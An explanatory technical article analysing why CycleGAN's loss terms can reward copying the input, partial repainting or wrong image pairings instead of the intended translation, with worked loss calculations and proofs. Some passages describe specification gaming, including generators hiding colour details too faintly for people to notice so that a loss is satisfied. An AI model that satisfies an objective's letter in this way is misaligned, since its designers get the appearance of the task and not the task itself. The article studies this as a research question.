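# Misspecified Training Objectives: What CycleGAN's Loss Rewards and What Its Designers Wanted

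## What CycleGAN is asked to do, and what its designers want

CycleGAN is a method for training neural networks to turn one kind of image into another, such as horses into zebras or aerial photographs into maps. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* and reported good results on many such tasks. But when they trained CycleGAN to turn dogs into cats, it returned the dogs almost unchanged.

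Training adjusts a network to reduce a number, and the designers try to choose a number that goes down when the network does what they want. Nobody has a formula for how well a picture of a cat corresponds to a picture of a dog, so CycleGAN's designers used a substitute with several parts that a computer can calculate. The details of those parts determine how far the substitute departs from what the designers wanted.

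### A loss and the goal behind it

Training adjusts a network to lower a number called the loss, or training objective. Each step runs the network on an example, computes the loss, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each of the network's adjustable parameters would lower it, and moves them all slightly in the better direction. CycleGAN repeats this through 200 passes over its training images. The intended goal, meaning what the designers want the trained system to do, affects this process only through the loss and, more indirectly, through the training images and the network's design.

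Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three kinds of specification in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, for instance a robot that moves a mug without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer wrote down, perhaps a penalty for slowness plus a penalty for coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does. Some design specifications are good substitutes for the ideal, such as counting the mistakes on a fixed set of labelled pictures when the goal is to classify any picture correctly. Rudner and Toner observe that machine learning has advanced fastest on tasks where a good enough substitute is easy to find.

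Producing images is a harder case. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) invokes King Midas to warn about the most obvious loss, the squared distance between the predicted pixels and the true ones. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) given the network's input, a network that predicts either one has a loss of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5. A network that predicts mid-grey has a loss of 0.25 every time. The loss therefore favours grey, even though no real photograph has grey in that spot, and the network produces blurred images when its designers wanted sharp, plausible ones.

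### Paired and unpaired data

Isola and colleagues built a system called pix2pix that learns from paired data: for every input image $x$, the training set also holds the correct output $y$. One of their collections has 400 façades, each with a diagram of its architectural parts. Leaving aside some random noise in the network, the pix2pix loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1-D(x,G(x)))] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\|y-G(x)\|_1\big].$$

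$G$ is the generator, which translates the image, and $D$ is the discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training images, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. The last term, which has a weight of 100, compares the translation directly with the correct output. The discriminator terms penalise blur, since a blurred image is easy to identify as fake.

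Paired training data defines most of the task before anyone writes a loss. Each training image comes with an image of the same scene in the other domain, so the loss only has to measure how far the model's output is from that image.

For many tasks, paired training images don't exist. No photograph shows a particular horse as a zebra, so Zhu and colleagues trained on 939 pictures of wild horses and 1,177 of zebras, with no information about which horse goes with which zebra. Paired images are also scarce in medicine. *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) aims to produce magnetic resonance images of the brain from CT scans, for patients who have had only the CT. The paper notes that aligned pairs are difficult to assemble because hospitals take the two scans on different machines, in different sessions and with different fields of view.

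Two unordered sets carry much less information than pairs do. *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (Liu, Breuel and Kautz, 2017) explains the difference in terms of probability. Pairs are samples from a joint distribution, which describes which images in one domain belong with which images in the other. Separate sets give only the two marginal distributions, which describe how common each sort of image is within its own domain. Infinitely many joint distributions share the same marginals, so we can't infer anything about the matching from the sets alone. Suppose half the dogs are black and half are white, and the same is true of the cats. A translation that keeps the coat colour and one that swaps it would both produce equal numbers of black and white cats, so the photographs give no reason to prefer either.

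The goal is to show the same scene as it would appear in the other domain, but this is hard to write as a loss. The map that achieves it is called the content-preserving map, $T$, here. If designers had $T$, the loss could simply be the average distance between $G(x)$ and $T(x)$, but they would then have little need to train anything. Paired examples give the value of $T$ at a number of sample points. Without pairs, a designer needs a formula for "same scene" that can compare a horse picture with a zebra picture while ignoring exactly the differences that should be there. Pixel distance fails because it penalizes every stripe. Distance between features extracted by another network works better, but somebody has to decide which features a translation should preserve, and the answer depends on the task. For example, the shape of the head can stay roughly the same when a horse becomes a zebra,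 but it has to change when a dog becomes a cat.

Zhu and colleagues say that for tasks like horse-to-zebra, the desired output is not even well defined. They present it as a strength that CycleGAN needs no task-specific measure of similarity between input and output. Without such a measure, the loss has to express the goal indirectly, through constraints that a computer can check on unpaired images. *Reusing Discriminators for Encoding* (2020), which presents a later translation method, calls the unpaired problem ill-posed and treats the cycle-consistency and identity terms as extra constraints that make up for the missing pairs.

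### The loss, term by term

CycleGAN trains two generators together. $G$ turns images of domain $X$ into images of domain $Y$ (horses into zebras, say), and $F$ does the reverse. Each domain has its own discriminator, $D_X$ for horses and $D_Y$ for zebras.

The adversarial loss rewards a generator for outputs that the discriminator takes for real. In its original form, for $G$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1-D_Y(G(x)))],$$

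where $D_Y$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, higher for images that look real. Training raises this expression by adjusting $D_Y$ and lowers it by adjusting $G$, in alternation. The purpose is to prevent outputs that do not look like members of the target domain at all.

In practice Zhu and colleagues trained with a different version, the least-squares loss from Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*. The discriminator minimises

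$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(D_Y(y)-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_Y(G(x))^2\big],$$

and the generator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(D_Y(G(x))-1)^2\big].$$

Training moves the discriminator's output towards 1 on real images and 0 on generated ones, while it moves the generator towards images that the discriminator scores as 1. Mao and colleagues object to the logarithmic loss because it produces almost no error for a generated image on the "real" side of the discriminator's boundary, even if that image is still far from any real one, so the generator gets almost no correction. Squared error continues to correct such images. Zhu and colleagues say they switched to squared error because it was more stable and produced better pictures.

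The best attainable score on this term is easy to work out, and it matters later. Write $p_Y(v)$ for how often an image $v$ occurs among real zebra pictures and $p_G(v)$ for how often $G$ produces it. From the formula that Mao and colleagues derive, the ideal discriminator outputs

$$D_Y^*(v) = \frac{p_Y(v)}{p_Y(v)+p_G(v)}.$$

When the outputs of $G$ have exactly the same distribution as real zebra pictures, the ideal discriminator outputs ½ for every picture. The generator's loss is then $(½-1)^2 = ¼$, the lowest it can reach against an ideal discriminator. Because $D_Y$ never receives the horse picture, the loss depends only on the outputs as a collection and stays at ¼ whichever horse $G$ turns into which zebra.

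In pix2pix the discriminator receives the input along with the output, so it can penalise a mismatch. When Isola and colleagues withheld the input from the discriminator and trained on street scenes with the adversarial term alone, the generator collapsed into producing nearly the same picture for every input. A standard recognition network labelled 22% of the pixels in these pictures correctly, compared with 57% when the discriminator received the input.

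CycleGAN has no pairs with which to train such a discriminator. Zhu and colleagues therefore faced two troubles with the adversarial loss on its own. It permits any pairing of inputs with outputs, and in their experience it tended towards mode collapse, where one output serves for every input. They added the cycle-consistency loss against both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(G(x))-x\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(F(y))-y\|_1\big].$$

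The CycleGAN paper compares cycle consistency to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should return the original sentence. The generators turn a horse into a zebra and back into a horse, and the cycle-consistency loss penalizes every pixel where the second horse differs from the first. A collapsed generator, which produces the same zebra for every horse, has a very high loss because $F$ cannot restore 939 different horses from one zebra.

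The protection is weaker against wrong pairings. The term penalises translations that lose information, but not those that $F$ can reverse. The swapped coat colours in the toy case incur no penalty, because $F$ can swap them back. Liu and colleagues note that their own method's assumption, that corresponding images share a common underlying code, implies cycle-consistency but is not implied by it. The formula also compares $x$ only with its reconstruction, never with $G(x)$, the image that a user of the system would see.

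The identity loss came in for a narrower purpose. When Zhu and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn Monet's paintings into photographs, it often turned paintings of daytime into photographs of sunset. They explain that the adversarial and cycle-consistency losses may rate such a mapping just as highly as one that keeps the time of day. To hold the colours in place they added

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}}(G,F) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(y)-y\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(x)-x\|_1\big].$$

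The identity loss feeds $G$, the network that turns paintings into photographs, an image $y$ that is already a photograph, and penalises any change $G$ makes to it. It does not penalise $G$ for changing a painting. The loss affects paintings only indirectly. Because the same network processes both kinds of image, learning to preserve colours in photographs tends to make it preserve them in paintings too, though the formula does not guarantee this.

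Zhu and colleagues took the idea of an identity term from Taigman, Polyak and Wolf (2016), whose system in *Unsupervised Cross-Domain Image Generation* turned photographs of faces into cartoon avatars and pictures of house numbers into handwritten digits. That system also had a content term, which required a separately trained recognition network to give similar outputs for the input and its translation. This is a direct, if rough, measure of preserved content. On the digits, a classifier recognised 90.66% of the translated images correctly under the full loss, 88.40% without the identity term, 74.55% without the content term and 5.28% without either. The identity term therefore helped only modestly when another term compared the translation with its source. CycleGAN kept the identity term but had no such comparison and relied on the round trip instead.

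### Weights and networks

The complete loss, on tasks that use all the terms, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F,D_X) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F) + 0.5\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}}(G,F).$$

Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda = 10$ in all their experiments, which makes the weight of the identity loss 5. Their appendix gives that weight for only two tasks, turning Monet's paintings into photographs and giving smartphone pictures of flowers the shallow focus of a larger camera. It has no entry for dogs and cats. If that run followed the general training procedure, it didn't use the identity loss, so something else must explain why the dogs were unchanged.

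In the version of the loss that Zhang and colleagues use, pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the cycle-consistency loss in its usual form is an average over pixels. With the weight of 10, an average reconstruction error of 0.1, or 5% of the brightness range, therefore adds $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the loss. The generator's adversarial loss is also 1 for a translation that the discriminator scores at 0, meaning certainly fake.

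CycleGAN's generators follow a design from *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei, 2016). Their core is a chain of residual blocks, nine of them for images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each block adds a learned change to its input, so a block that has learned no change returns its input. Johnson and colleagues called the ease of learning to return the input "an appealing property", since in most image tasks the output should share structure with the input. This suits recolouring a landscape, but when the task is turning dogs into cats, returning the input unchanged is the least helpful answer and also among the easiest to learn. *CycleGAN with Better Cycles* (Wang and Lin, 2018) reports a similar problem with zebras and horses, where the generators were close to returning their input by the third of 200 training passes.

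Each discriminator looks at overlapping squares of 70 by 70 pixels, rates every square as real or fake, and averages the ratings. Each square covers about 7.5% of a 256 by 256 image. Isola and colleagues tried several patch sizes and had good reason to prefer this one. In their generated street scenes, a recognition network labelled 66% of pixels correctly when the discriminator used 70-pixel patches, but only 42% when it took in the whole image. They also note that a patch discriminator treats pixels further apart than one patch as independent, and they call it a form of "texture/style loss". Fur and stripes fit inside a patch, but the overall proportions of an animal that fills the frame do not, so this kind of discriminator is poorly suited to detecting errors in a dog's outline.

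Later work still uses much of CycleGAN's training setup. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) keep the cycle weight of 10, the least-squares adversarial loss, the nine residual blocks and the 70-pixel patches. Their only change to the loss is how the cycle-consistency term measures error. They also add a connection that sums the generator's input with its output, so a generator whose layers produce zero returns its input exactly. *CycleDiff* (2025) replaces much of the architecture with diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in steps, but keeps both the cycle-consistency and identity losses.

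### Four ways a loss and a goal come apart

People use "bad loss" loosely for several different faults, which require different evidence and different repairs. Four of them matter for CycleGAN.

- The loss can prefer a wrong output to the right one. It is then misspecified. Squared pixel distance, which scores a blur above any sharp picture, is an example.
- The loss can give right and wrong outputs the same best score. It is then underspecified. Turning a daytime painting into a sunset photograph may cost CycleGAN nothing under the adversarial and cycle-consistency losses.
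- The loss can demand something that no honest solution can deliver. Wang and Lin's example is a coloured boot that becomes a line drawing and then has to become the same boot again, colour included, although an honest line drawing does not record colour.
- Training can fail to reach the best score. Wang and Lin once found, at the sixth pass, that both generators had learned to invert colours, which satisfied the cycle-consistency loss and looked nothing like the target domain, and they judged that generators caught in such a state were unlikely to escape it.

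The boot example also borders on misspecification. The cycle-consistency loss assumes that each image in one domain has exactly one partner in the other. *Topology-aware Pathological Consistency Matching for Weakly-Paired IHC Virtual Staining* (2026), a paper on generating images of tissue as another stain would show it, says this assumption often fails when the images correspond only loosely. According to *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026), the constraint tends to force the translated image to preserve everything needed to reconstruct the input. If the generators leave the boot's colour out of the drawing, they can't reliably restore it, and the loss rises. Storing the colour in the drawing, too faintly for people to notice, lowers the loss, so training favours generators that do this. It is still useful to treat this case separately, because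 the fault lies in one specific requirement that a designer could drop or relax.

In Rudner and Toner's terms, stalled training is a gap between the design specification and the revealed specification, where the loss may be fine but the system has not met it. The other faults are gaps between the ideal specification and the design specification. Specification gaming, the general name for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without the intended outcome, also belongs in this second group. Longer training or a better network can fix stalled training. Neither can make the system favour right outputs over wrong ones when the loss scores them equally, and either may well make the results worse when the loss prefers the wrong output.

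Zhu and colleagues thought the failure to turn dogs into cats might come from their generators, whose design suits changes of colour and texture better than changes of shape. If so, the loss would reward a proper cat but the networks failed to produce one, and a more capable generator trained with the same loss should succeed. But the loss itself might also score a nearly unchanged dog at least as well as the cats the generators can produce, in which case a more capable generator might only copy the dog more accurately.

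## How the three loss terms together favour keeping the input

Simple arithmetic largely settles whether CycleGAN's loss can be lower for an unchanged dog image than for an attempted translation into a cat. In the copy solution, both generators return whatever image they receive, so $G(v)=v$ and $F(v)=v$ for any image $v$.

If both generators copy their input, the cycle-consistency loss is zero, because copying a picture twice leaves the same picture. The identity loss is also zero, because copying changes nothing. Neither loss can go below zero, so even a perfect translator can do no better than copying on these two terms.

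Only the adversarial loss penalizes copying. When $G$ copies its input, it outputs ordinary horse pictures. If none of them could be mistaken for a zebra picture, the ideal discriminator scores them all at 0 and the generator's least-squares loss is $(0-1)^2 = 1$. The same applies in the other direction, so the total for copying is 2. Generators whose outputs match the target domains perfectly have a loss of ¼ in each direction, or 0.5 in total. Translating can therefore lower the adversarial loss by at most 1.5 compared with copying.

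Zhu and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn label maps of street scenes into photographs using only the cycle-consistency loss, without the adversarial loss. The outputs did not resemble photographs of streets, and a recognition network labelled 22% of their pixels correctly, compared with 52% under the full loss.

### The break-even error

A real translator makes some errors when it reconstructs images. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the average error per pixel value is the same number $e$ in all four comparisons that the loss makes: a horse sent to zebra and back, a zebra sent to horse and back, a zebra passed through $G$, and a horse passed through $F$. With a cycle weight of 10 and an identity weight of 5, the totals are

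$$\text{copying: } 2 \qquad\qquad \text{translating: } 0.5 + 10e + 10e + 5e + 5e = 0.5 + 30e.$$

Copying has a lower total loss than translating when $30e > 1.5$, or $e > 0.05$. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this is about 6 of the 255 steps between black and white. Without the identity loss, the translator's total loss is $0.5+20e$ and the threshold rises to 0.075, or about 10 steps.

Even a small reconstruction error can cancel most of what translating gains. Suppose a zebra fills a quarter of a photograph, and its dark and light stripes differ by 1 on the scale from −1 to 1. A horse picture with no trace of the stripes does not record where they were. When $G$ restores the zebra, it may paint realistic stripes in different places, so that half of the animal's pixels are wrong. The average error over the photograph is then $0.25 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.125$. Multiplied by the cycle weight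 of 10, this becomes 1.25, which is most of the 1.5 that translating could gain. Wang and Lin found that their generator could not fully remove the stripes when it turned zebras into horses, and they blame the cycle-consistency loss. They think any realistic stripes in the reconstruction should count as consistent, whether or not they match the original ones.

The calculation depends on the code averaging errors over pixels, although the published formula reads as a sum. A copy of the designers' PyTorch code, *cycle gan model*, measures the cycle and identity errors with a standard function that averages by default. It multiplies the two cycle errors by 10 and the two identity errors by 5, then adds the two adversarial losses unweighted. SimpleGAN, an independent implementation, writes out the average. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so if the code summed the errors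 instead, a total error of 0.05 across the image would be enough to give copying a lower loss.

The code also turns on the identity loss by default, whereas the CycleGAN paper lists it for only two tasks. The stricter threshold of 0.05 therefore applies to anyone who runs the code unchanged. *VitiForge*, a study that generates images of diseased grapevine leaves from photographs of healthy ones, uses the same weights and pixel scale.

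Other projects have moved the threshold much further. *Improvement in Image Quality of Low-Dose CT of Canines* reports an adversarial weight of 0.1, a cycle weight of 10 and an identity weight of 2, chosen mainly to bring the terms to a similar size. If its adversarial loss behaved like CycleGAN's, translating would lower the adversarial term by at most $0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.15$ and raise the other two terms by $24e$, so the break-even error is about 0.006, less than one grey level. This may do little harm when removing noise from a scan, since the output should be almost the same picture as the input. The same weights would be a poor choice for translating between dogs and cats, which requires larger changes to the picture.

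### When copying wins and when it doesn't

A flawless translator that can be reversed exactly and leaves target-domain images unchanged has $e=0$ and a total loss of 0.5, compared with 2 for copying. With unlimited network capacity and perfect training, the loss therefore favours this translator. But a good but imperfect translator can have a higher loss than generators that return their input unchanged.

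So the capacity of the networks matters. If the generators can produce a convincing cat but can't restore the original dog to within a few grey levels, copying may well have the lower loss. A more capable pair could bring $e$ below the threshold, either by translating more precisely or by storing the missing details where people don't notice them.

The identity loss also requires $G$ to distinguish dogs from cats, because it must change the dogs and leave the cats alone. Suppose $G$ can't distinguish some dogs from some cats, and changes both by an average of 0.15 per pixel value. The identity loss for those cats is $5 \times 0.15 = 0.75$. Translating the dogs can lower the adversarial loss by at most $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Any larger change adds more to the identity loss than it can remove from the adversarial loss, at least on the images that $G$ confuses.

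Copying also costs less than 2 when the domains overlap. The general formula for its adversarial loss in one direction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\left(\frac{p_X(x)}{p_X(x)+p_Y(x)}\right)^2\right],$$

which is 1 when the domains share no images and ¼ when they are identical. Many of the patches that CycleGAN's discriminators rate, such as grass or sky, could come from either domain. If half the patches in each picture are of this kind, copying costs $0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.625$ in each direction. The possible gain from translating falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the break-even error falls to 0.025, about 3 grey levels.

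The reasoning above is based on the scores of finished solutions, but adversarial training does not simply search for the lowest score. Each generator takes small steps against a discriminator that is also changing. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* that accompany the CycleGAN code, it is normal for the least-squares losses of both networks to go up and down. The discriminators are not ideal either, since Zhu and colleagues halve the discriminator's loss to make it learn more slowly than the generator, and train it on a store of 50 earlier outputs as well as new ones.

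Wang and Lin observed that their discriminators' outputs stayed at about 0.3 for most of training. If this was the typical score of a translated image, the generator's adversarial loss was $(0.3-1)^2 = 0.49$ in each direction, rather than the ideal 0.25. Such a translator's total loss would equal a copy's loss of 2 at an error of 0.034, or about 4 grey levels. But a discriminator this far from ideal might also score copies above 0, which would lower the loss for copying as well. The threshold of 0.05 is therefore best treated as a rough estimate, good enough to show that ordinary reconstruction errors are large enough to matter, but not to predict which training runs will end in copying.

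### Changing the texture and keeping the shape

A generator can repaint an animal's fur and leave its outline alone, and this compromise can score better than either copying the animal or fully reshaping it. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. A repainted dog receives 0.4 from the discriminator and is easy to restore, with $e = 0.02$. A dog fully reshaped into a cat matches the target domain perfectly but is harder to restore, with $e = 0.06$.

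| Solution | Adversarial loss | Cycle loss, weighted | Identity loss, weighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Repaint it, keep the shape | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.32 |
| Reshape it fully | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 2.30 |

The repainted dog has the lowest loss, although what the designers wanted was the reshaped cat.

The network architectures make the compromise easy to learn. Repainting changes the features that the patch discriminators can detect, so it achieves most of the available improvement in adversarial loss, and it suits generators built from residual blocks. Moving a muzzle or an ear is harder because the generator also has to fill in whatever was behind it, and the other generator has to reconstruct the original image to within a few grey levels.

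Colour is the easiest thing to change, because a network can usually reverse the change exactly. By the tenth of 200 training passes, the generator that Wang and Lin trained to turn zebras into horses had learned to turn yellow grass green. They inspected the training images and found that the horse pictures generally had greener grass than the zebra pictures. Turning the grass green lowers the adversarial loss and adds almost nothing to the cycle-consistency loss, even though it leaves the animal unchanged. This run also shows that near-copying early in training can be temporary, since the generators stopped doing it once they learned a change that lowered the adversarial loss and was easy to reverse.

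### The bias towards minimal mappings

CycleGAN can favour small changes even when larger ones would have an equally good loss. In *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation*, de Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019) note that infinitely many mappings can satisfy CycleGAN's adversarial and cycle-consistency requirements perfectly, yet in practice the method often finds a sensible one. They attribute this to a bias towards minimal mappings, which move each input as little as possible while still producing the target distribution.

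CycleGAN's bias towards small changes helps when the correct translation is a small change, but does harm when it isn't. Two tasks with points on a plane illustrate this. In the first, the target set is the original set shifted to a new position, and CycleGAN correctly learns to shift each point across. In the second, the target set is both shifted and rotated. The correct mapping would also rotate the points, but CycleGAN again learns something close to the shortest route and so matches many points with the wrong partners.

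Their experiment with handwritten digits measured this preference. Each image in one domain shows either a 0 on the left or a 1 on the right. In the other domain, the 0s are on the right and the 1s are on the left. There are two reasonable ways to translate between them. A generator can keep the position and change the digit, or keep the digit and move it to the other side. Both produce images that belong to the target domain. CycleGAN consistently kept the position, so it scored 99.9% when the experimenters wanted that translation and 0% when they wanted the digit to move. The domains were identical in both cases, so the network could not have learned from the training data which translation they wanted.

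Redrawing a digit in place changes fewer pixels than erasing it and drawing it again on the other side. CycleGAN's outputs belonged to the target domain 99.9% of the time, so the adversarial loss had worked and the model was not just copying its inputs. The bias toward keeping the input affected which of the acceptable outputs each input received.

De Bézenac and colleagues propose making the preference explicit. The designer chooses a cost $c(x,y)$ that is low when two images have the same meaning, and training looks for the mapping $T$ that minimises

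$$\int c(x,T(x))\,d\alpha(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad T_\sharp\alpha = \beta.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the distributions of the two domains, and the condition requires $T$ to turn one into the other. This is the classical optimal transport problem of finding the lowest-cost way to rearrange one distribution into another. If the distributions have densities and the cost is a strictly convex function of the difference $x-y$, exactly one mapping solves it. This mapping is invertible, and its inverse is the lowest-cost mapping in the other direction, so cycle consistency follows without a separate loss.

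Their method kept the digit's position, as CycleGAN did, when the cost was plain squared distance. To make it move the digits, they trained a classifier to recognise position, found the features it relied on and removed those features from the cost. The method then moved the correct digit to the correct side 83.4% of the time. This took extra information about the task, because someone had to decide that the position could change while the digit stayed the same.

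Researchers differ on where CycleGAN's own bias comes from. Menier, Bucci and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Methods*, attribute it to the cycle-consistency loss, because a small transformation retains more of the input, which makes reconstruction easier. The break-even calculation supports this for imperfect generators. But the cycle-consistency loss can't explain a preference between two mappings that both reconstruct their inputs perfectly, because it is zero for both.

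The network and its starting weights may also explain why the output stays close to the input. If every block of a residual network adds only a small change, the output must lie near the input. De Bézenac and colleagues varied the initialisation gain, which sets the scale of the random starting weights, on a simple matching task. With a gain of 0.01, CycleGAN matched the points correctly. With a gain of 1, it lost the correct matching. Across five runs at each setting, larger gains moved the points further and gave less accurate results. The loss had not changed, so at least on this task the tendency toward small movements depended heavily on the starting weights.

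The *Frequently Asked Questions* gives similar evidence from practice. CycleGAN's designers saw generators get stuck inverting colours, and this happened less often when the starting weights had a smaller spread. Both explanations are probably partly right. Small starting weights favour small changes at first, and the cycle-consistency loss then penalises larger changes that the generators can't yet reverse. However, the experiments on starting weights used points and simple distributions, so they don't show how much each cause contributes in photographs of animals.

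### Sweeps of the loss weights

If the pixel terms encourage copying, raising their weights should produce translations that stay closer to the input. With a cycle weight of $\lambda$ and an identity weight of $\lambda/2$, the break-even error is $0.5/\lambda$, which falls from 0.5 when $\lambda = 1$ to 0.01 when $\lambda = 50$.

*Shape-aware synthesis of pathological lung CT scans using CycleGAN* (2024) provides the clearest published case, though it involves a penalty that CycleGAN does not have. The system it describes adds signs of disease to lung scans, with an extra pixel-difference loss to preserve the lung's shape. Its developers tried a weight of 0 and weights from 1 to 10. The network altered the lung's shape at 0 and added less and less diseased texture at 2 and above, so they settled on 1. The usable range was narrow and well below 10, the usual weight for cycle consistency. However,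 the comparison was visual, and the figures don't transfer directly to CycleGAN's loss terms.

The identity loss has a similar reputation. The *Frequently Asked Questions* recommend it to counter inverted colours, with a weight of 0.1 or 1.0 times the cycle weight, but warn that it makes the generator "more conservative" and that the change "may not be as dramatic". MMagic's *image2image*, the documentation of an image-editing toolbox, gives the same warning. It compares results with and without the default identity loss using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

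| Task | Default identity loss | No identity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Horse to zebra | 64.5 | 74.8 |
| Zebra to horse | 141.2 | 134.4 |
| Summer to winter | 83.7 | 83.1 |
| Winter to summer | 72.8 | 73.5 |

The identity loss improved the horse-to-zebra score by about 10 points, and MMagic lists a gap of about 15 points in the same direction for the official implementation. This counts against a simple rule that the identity loss does harm by making generators change too little. A plausible reason is that it discourages needless changes to the background, while the adversarial loss is still strong enough to produce stripes. Zebra-to-horse translation scored slightly better without the identity loss, and the scores for the season translations barely changed. The measure compares whole collections of images, so it can't show whether each output corresponds to its input.

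The evidence on the cycle weight is thinner. *Exploring constraints on CycleGAN-based CBCT enhancement for adaptive radiotherapy* (2021), a paper on improving a type of CT scan used in cancer treatment, explains that a higher weight gives better reconstructions but can make the translated images worse. Finding a good value usually means training the model repeatedly, which may be impractical for large three-dimensional networks. *Face Transfer with Generative Adversarial Network* (2017) reports that some datasets are more prone to mode collapse than others, and concludes that the balance between the cycle and adversarial losses should vary with the dataset. Lowering the cycle weight to avoid copying can therefore bring back mode collapse, which the cycle term was meant to prevent.

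*GANomics* tested a range of cycle weights, though on gene-activity measurements rather than images and with an additional loss term. Training was stable at weights of 1, 5 and 10, but at 50 the cycle-consistency loss dominated the other terms. This fits the direction of the break-even calculation, but stable training at 10 does not show that 10 is low enough for the model to turn a dog into a cat.

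A single weight for the cycle-consistency loss may not suit a whole training run. Wang and Lin found that the loss stabilised training early on but later hindered realistic images. They recommend reducing its weight gradually, but not to zero, because the generators would then be too loosely constrained. Even with a reduced weight, one of their failed outputs had zebra stripes in the background around the horse.

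## Proofs that a perfect loss does not single out the right translation

A more capable network could remove the reconstruction errors that make copying competitive, but it would not fix wrong pairings, because some wrong translations exactly match the target domain and exactly reconstruct every image. Several groups have proved that such translations exist under weak conditions. The simplest case uses single numbers instead of images.

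### Two normal distributions

Suppose two cameras each measure a scene's brightness as a single number. Readings from the first camera (domain $X$) follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The second camera always reads 3 higher, so its readings (domain $Y$) are normal with mean 3 and variance 1. Nobody recorded which readings came from the same scene. The content-preserving map is $G(x)=x+3$, and its inverse is $F(y)=y-3$.

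The reversed pair is $G'(x)=3-x$ and $F'(y)=3-y$. A bell curve around 0 is symmetric, so $-x$ has the same distribution as $x$, and $3-x$ has the same distribution as $x+3$. Both maps therefore get the best possible adversarial loss. The round trip is also exact, since $3-(3-x)=x$. Yet the reversed map gets nearly every scene wrong. For example, a bright scene that reads 2 on the first camera should read 5 on the second, but the reversed map gives 1.

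The two maps differ only in that one replaces $x$ with $-x$ before translating. This replacement is a measure-preserving automorphism, an invertible map from a domain to itself that leaves its distribution unchanged. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) gives the general form $-x+2\mu$, which reflects each value about the mean. Photographs can have similar symmetries. If horses face left as often as right, flipping every picture horizontally is an automorphism. $G$ could then turn left-facing horses into right-facing zebras without increasing the loss, as long as $F$ flipped them back.

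The identity loss does give the two maps slightly different scores. It measures how much $G$ changes a reading $y$ that already belongs to $Y$, and how much $F$ changes a reading already in $X$. With the right map, $G$ adds 3 and $F$ subtracts 3, so the loss over both directions is 6. The reversed map changes $y$ by $|3-2y|$. Since $3-2y$ has mean −3 and standard deviation 2, the average change is about 3.12, or 6.23 over both directions.

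| Translation | Adversarial loss | Cycle-consistency loss | Identity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x+3$ (right) | 0.5 | 0 | 6.0 |
| $3-x$ (reversed) | 0.5 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Copy the input | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

The values in the table are unweighted, and the adversarial losses are the two generators' least-squares losses against ideal discriminators. The loss for copying is 1.7 here rather than 2 because the two bell curves overlap a little.

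Changing the weight of the identity loss doesn't help much. With a weight $w$, the total loss is $0.5+6w$ for the right map and 1.7 for copying, so copying has the lower loss once $w$ exceeds 0.2. At any smaller weight, the right map's loss is lower than the reversed map's by less than 0.05. Measuring brightness in different units would change the threshold of 0.2 but not the 0.05.

The gap in identity loss between the right map and the reversed one also depends on how far apart the domains are. With means 1 apart, the losses are 2.0 and 3.6, which is a useful difference. With means 6 apart, they are 12.000 and 12.003.

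Even where the gap is large, the identity loss may favour the wrong translation. If the second camera produced photographic negatives, the designers would want $3-x$, but the identity loss would favour $x+3$ by the same margin.

The identity loss penalizes the right map in this example because normal distributions overlap, so $G$ must apply a single formula to both domains. It need not do so for horses and zebras. No picture belongs to both domains, so a flexible enough $G$ could translate every horse and leave every zebra unchanged, for an identity loss of zero. But a $G$ that pairs horses with the wrong zebras could also leave real zebras unchanged. When the domains share no images, the identity loss can therefore be zero for both right and wrong translations. It can then help only if the network's limits make what $G$ learns about zebras carry over to horses.

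### From one perfect solution to all of them

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, prove that the camera example is typical. They leave out the identity loss and write the adversarial loss as a divergence, a measure of difference between two distributions that is zero when the distributions match. A perfect solution has a total loss of zero, which corresponds to 0.5 in the least-squares version.

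Let $(G,F)$ be a perfect solution and $\varphi$ any measure-preserving automorphism of $X$. Their first result is that the pair

$$G'(x)=G(\varphi(x)), \qquad F'(y)=\varphi^{-1}(F(y))$$

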